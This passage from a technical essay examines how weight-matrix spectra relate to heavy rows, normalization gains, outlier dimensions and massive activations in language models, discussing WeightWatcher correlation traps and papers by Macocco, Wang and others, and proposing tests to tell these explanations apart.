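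WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing neural networks from their weights, uses the first of these shuffles. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) describes how the tool flattens the matrix into a list, shuffles all the entries and restores the original shape. It calls any singular value that still lies clearly above the random bulk a "correlation trap".

The name is somewhat misleading because shuffling destroys every relationship between specific entries, so a trap can depend only on the list of values in the matrix. In practice, either a few entries are enormous or the average entry is not zero, and shuffling preserves that average because it doesn't randomize signs. *SETOL* (2025), a theory paper the tool draws on, states that a trap implies an unusually large average entry, which is true only of the second cause. One entry of 157σ in a matrix of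 16.8 million entries raises the average by only 0.00001σ, far less than the average's random variation of 0.00024σ.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, found both localized and diffuse traps, which fits these two causes. They trained small networks for much longer than usual. The networks first memorized the training data, then learned to generalize ("grokking"), and eventually got worse on new data. A network trained on 1,000 images of digits had no traps during the first two phases. By the end, it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, accuracy on new examples fell from 97% to 68%, while the average number of traps per matrix rose from zero to 4.9.

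Prakash and Martin also found traps in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these models may be overfitted, but present the result only as a reason for further testing. A super weight large enough to produce a spectral outlier would also count as a trap, even in a model that generalizes well. Comparing the traps' positions with those of the largest weights would help distinguish these explanations.

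The trap test can't find heavy rows, because a doubled row leaves no outlier after all entries are shuffled. This also weakens a common argument about heavy-tailed spectra. *SETOL* shows a trained matrix whose spectrum has a heavy tail and whose shuffled copy has an ordinary random spectrum, and Martin attributes such tails to learned correlations. The comparison shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but uneven row lengths are part of that arrangement. If a hundred rows of a random matrix are scaled by factors between 1.5 and 5, the matrix has dozens of outliers even though its rows are independent, and shuffling all entries removes every one. Only shuffling within rows would show that the row lengths caused them.

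### Normalization gains

The column lengths of some matrices depend on how the model is stored. The query, key, value, gate and up-projection matrices each follow a normalization step that multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain γⱼ. *QuaRot* folds these gains into the matrices, which multiplies column j by γⱼ without changing the model's output.

Suppose one column of a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix is five times as long as the others, but its gain is 0.2 and all other gains are 1. The stored matrix has an outlying singular value of 327σ, whose right singular vector has 96% of its squared length on that column. Folding the gains into the matrix makes the column as long as the others and removes the outlier. If an ordinary column instead has a gain of 5, the same outlier appears only after folding.

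Folding multiplies each column's norm by the size of its gain and changes the singular values and both sets of singular vectors. It doesn't affect the kurtosis, max-to-median ratio or Hoyer sparsity of a single column, since every entry in the column changes by the same factor. The scores of rows do change, because each entry in a row gets a different factor. If the weights in a row are Gaussian, its expected kurtosis after folding is about

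3 · (mean of γ⁴) / (mean of γ²)².

For example, if half the gains are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the typical row's kurtosis rises from 3 to 4.9. A search that used 3 as the baseline would then flag nearly every row.

The stored matrix is the right one to use for studying how to compress it as it is. To learn which coordinates the computation depends on, it makes more sense to fold the gains into the matrix first, as *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a newer compression method, also does. Even folded matrices don't include the typical size of each activation, so a long column may still multiply a coordinate that is usually close to zero.

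Rows of the down-projection are easier to interpret. In Llama's layout, no gain acts between the down-projection and the residual stream, so a row's length directly affects how much the MLP writes to that coordinate. Column lengths are less meaningful, because rescaling a hidden unit can change them without changing the output.

### Spikes in the last down-projection

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct comparison between singular vectors and rogue dimensions, in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They studied the last layer of eight models using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They classed a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median activation was among the largest 1% of all activations in the layer. Unlike massive activations, these dimensions have large values for at least half of the inputs.

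In Appendix F, they computed the singular value decomposition of each model's last down-projection and looked for "spikes" in the left singular vectors, meaning entries more than three standard deviations from the mean. They did the same for the gains and biases of the final normalization step. Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions among its 5,120 coordinates, and the results were:

| Pythia-12B | Spikes | Spikes on outlier dimensions | Expected by chance |
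|---|---|---|---|
| First left singular vector | 7 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Second left singular vector | 43 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Normalization gains | 52 | 16 | 0.37 |
| Normalization biases | 39 | 20 | 0.27 |

The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, which is good evidence that the strongest left singular vectors can point to rogue dimensions. The pattern was similar in most of the other models, but in Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B only the down-projection seemed to contribute, and in StableLM-12B the overlap was clearest for the gains. The biases are not part of any weight matrix, so a search limited to matrices would miss their contribution.

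The spike counts don't show that heavy rows are responsible. The first singular vector has seven spikes, but an entry at exactly three standard deviations holds only 0.18% of the vector's squared length, so seven such entries would hold about 1.2%. A Gaussian vector of this length would have about 14 spikes. The first vector's lower count could mean that a few huge entries hold much of the squared length and leave the rest smaller than usual, or that the vector is unusually even. Kurtosis would distinguish these possibilities. The second vector's 43 spikes suggest a pattern across dozens of coordinates rather than one heavy row.

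Macocco and colleagues don't compare row norms or shuffle the matrices. Shuffling the entries within each row would be particularly useful, because the first two singular values would stay about the same if the outlier dimensions only had long rows, and would fall if those rows also shared input directions.

### Singular directions and high-norm tokens

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, used singular vectors to predict massive activations. Instead of decomposing one stored matrix, they approximated a whole transformer layer by a single matrix. For a token x on its own, attention is approximately A = A₂A₁A₀, where A₀ contains the normalization gains, A₁ is the value matrix and A₂ is the attention-output matrix. The MLP is approximately F = F₂F₁F₀, where F₀ contains the gains, F₁ is a linear fit to the non-linear part and F₂ is the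 down-projection. The layer is then

L = I + A + F + FA,

where I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream passing through unchanged.

In LLaMA-2-7B, tokens whose vectors are longer than 500 all point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. The leading left singular vector of L was within 6.1 degrees of their average direction in layer 2, where the large activations first appear, and within 2.9 degrees in layer 31, where the activations shrink again. Two random directions in this space would be almost perpendicular. The singular vector predicted the tokens' direction poorly in the layers in between, which makes sense because those layers mostly pass the large activations on unchanged.

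Layer 2 in the paper's numbering is block 1 counting from zero, the block that contains the model's super weight. The massive activations occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, so the high-norm direction must lie mostly along those two coordinates. The singular vector is 6.1 degrees from this direction, so 99% of its squared length lies along it. The singular vector, which is the layer's strong output direction, must therefore also be concentrated in those two coordinates.

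This is an intermediate case between a single heavy row and a pattern shared by all coordinates. The two outputs grow together in response to the same input. *OffQ* also reports that activation outliers mostly lie along one direction even though they affect several coordinates. Treating the two outputs as independent heavy rows would miss the direction they share, but a description of that direction also needs to list the coordinates involved.

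The right singular vectors show which inputs trigger the large activations. Wang and colleagues fed each right singular vector of F into the actual MLP of layer 2, and only the leading one produced a huge output. For tokens at the start of a text, the average vector length rose from 3.5 before this MLP to 932 after it. Just before the MLP, these tokens have a large component along the leading right singular vector, but usually not when they are in second position.

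The IPR of this right vector would measure how localized it is, and so show whether one input coordinate or many trigger the large activations. The result may differ from that for any single stored matrix, because F combines several matrices and includes the normalization gains.

### Heavy rows can be learned and useful

In most cases, a heavy row is probably something the model learned. Standard initialization gives every row of a matrix nearly the same length, so a row twice as long as the others is almost certainly a result of training. An outlying singular value caused by such a row is therefore evidence of learning, even though its localized left singular vector shows that it reflects a change in one output rather than a direction shared by many coordinates.

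There is also evidence that the affected coordinates can be useful. Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Original accuracy | With outlier dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
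| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In five of the models, the outlier dimensions increase the probability of common tokens such as "the", and the other coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Favoring common tokens is a sensible default because a few words make up much of any text. In Pythia-12B, most of the effect on accuracy appeared after the first 4,000 training steps, which also suggests that the model learned it.

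LLaMA-2-7B also depends on the massive activations that Wang and colleagues studied. When the researchers removed the component along the leading right singular vector before the MLP in layer 2, the high-norm tokens disappeared and the model produced random text.

But we can't infer usefulness from localization. Gemma-9B and OPT-13B perform almost as well without their outlier dimensions. Prakash and Martin found that a trap's localization was only a limited guide to whether it was harmful. Replacing most traps with random vectors either reduced accuracy further or made little difference.

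None of these experiments tests a heavy row directly, because zeroing a coordinate removes everything that all the blocks have written to it, not just one row's contribution. Two more specific tests would change only the heavy row. One would scale it down to the median row length, and the other would shuffle its weights while keeping its length. If only scaling raised perplexity, the model would depend on the row's size. If shuffling also raised it, the model would depend on which inputs the row combines, and the right singular vector would be worth interpreting.
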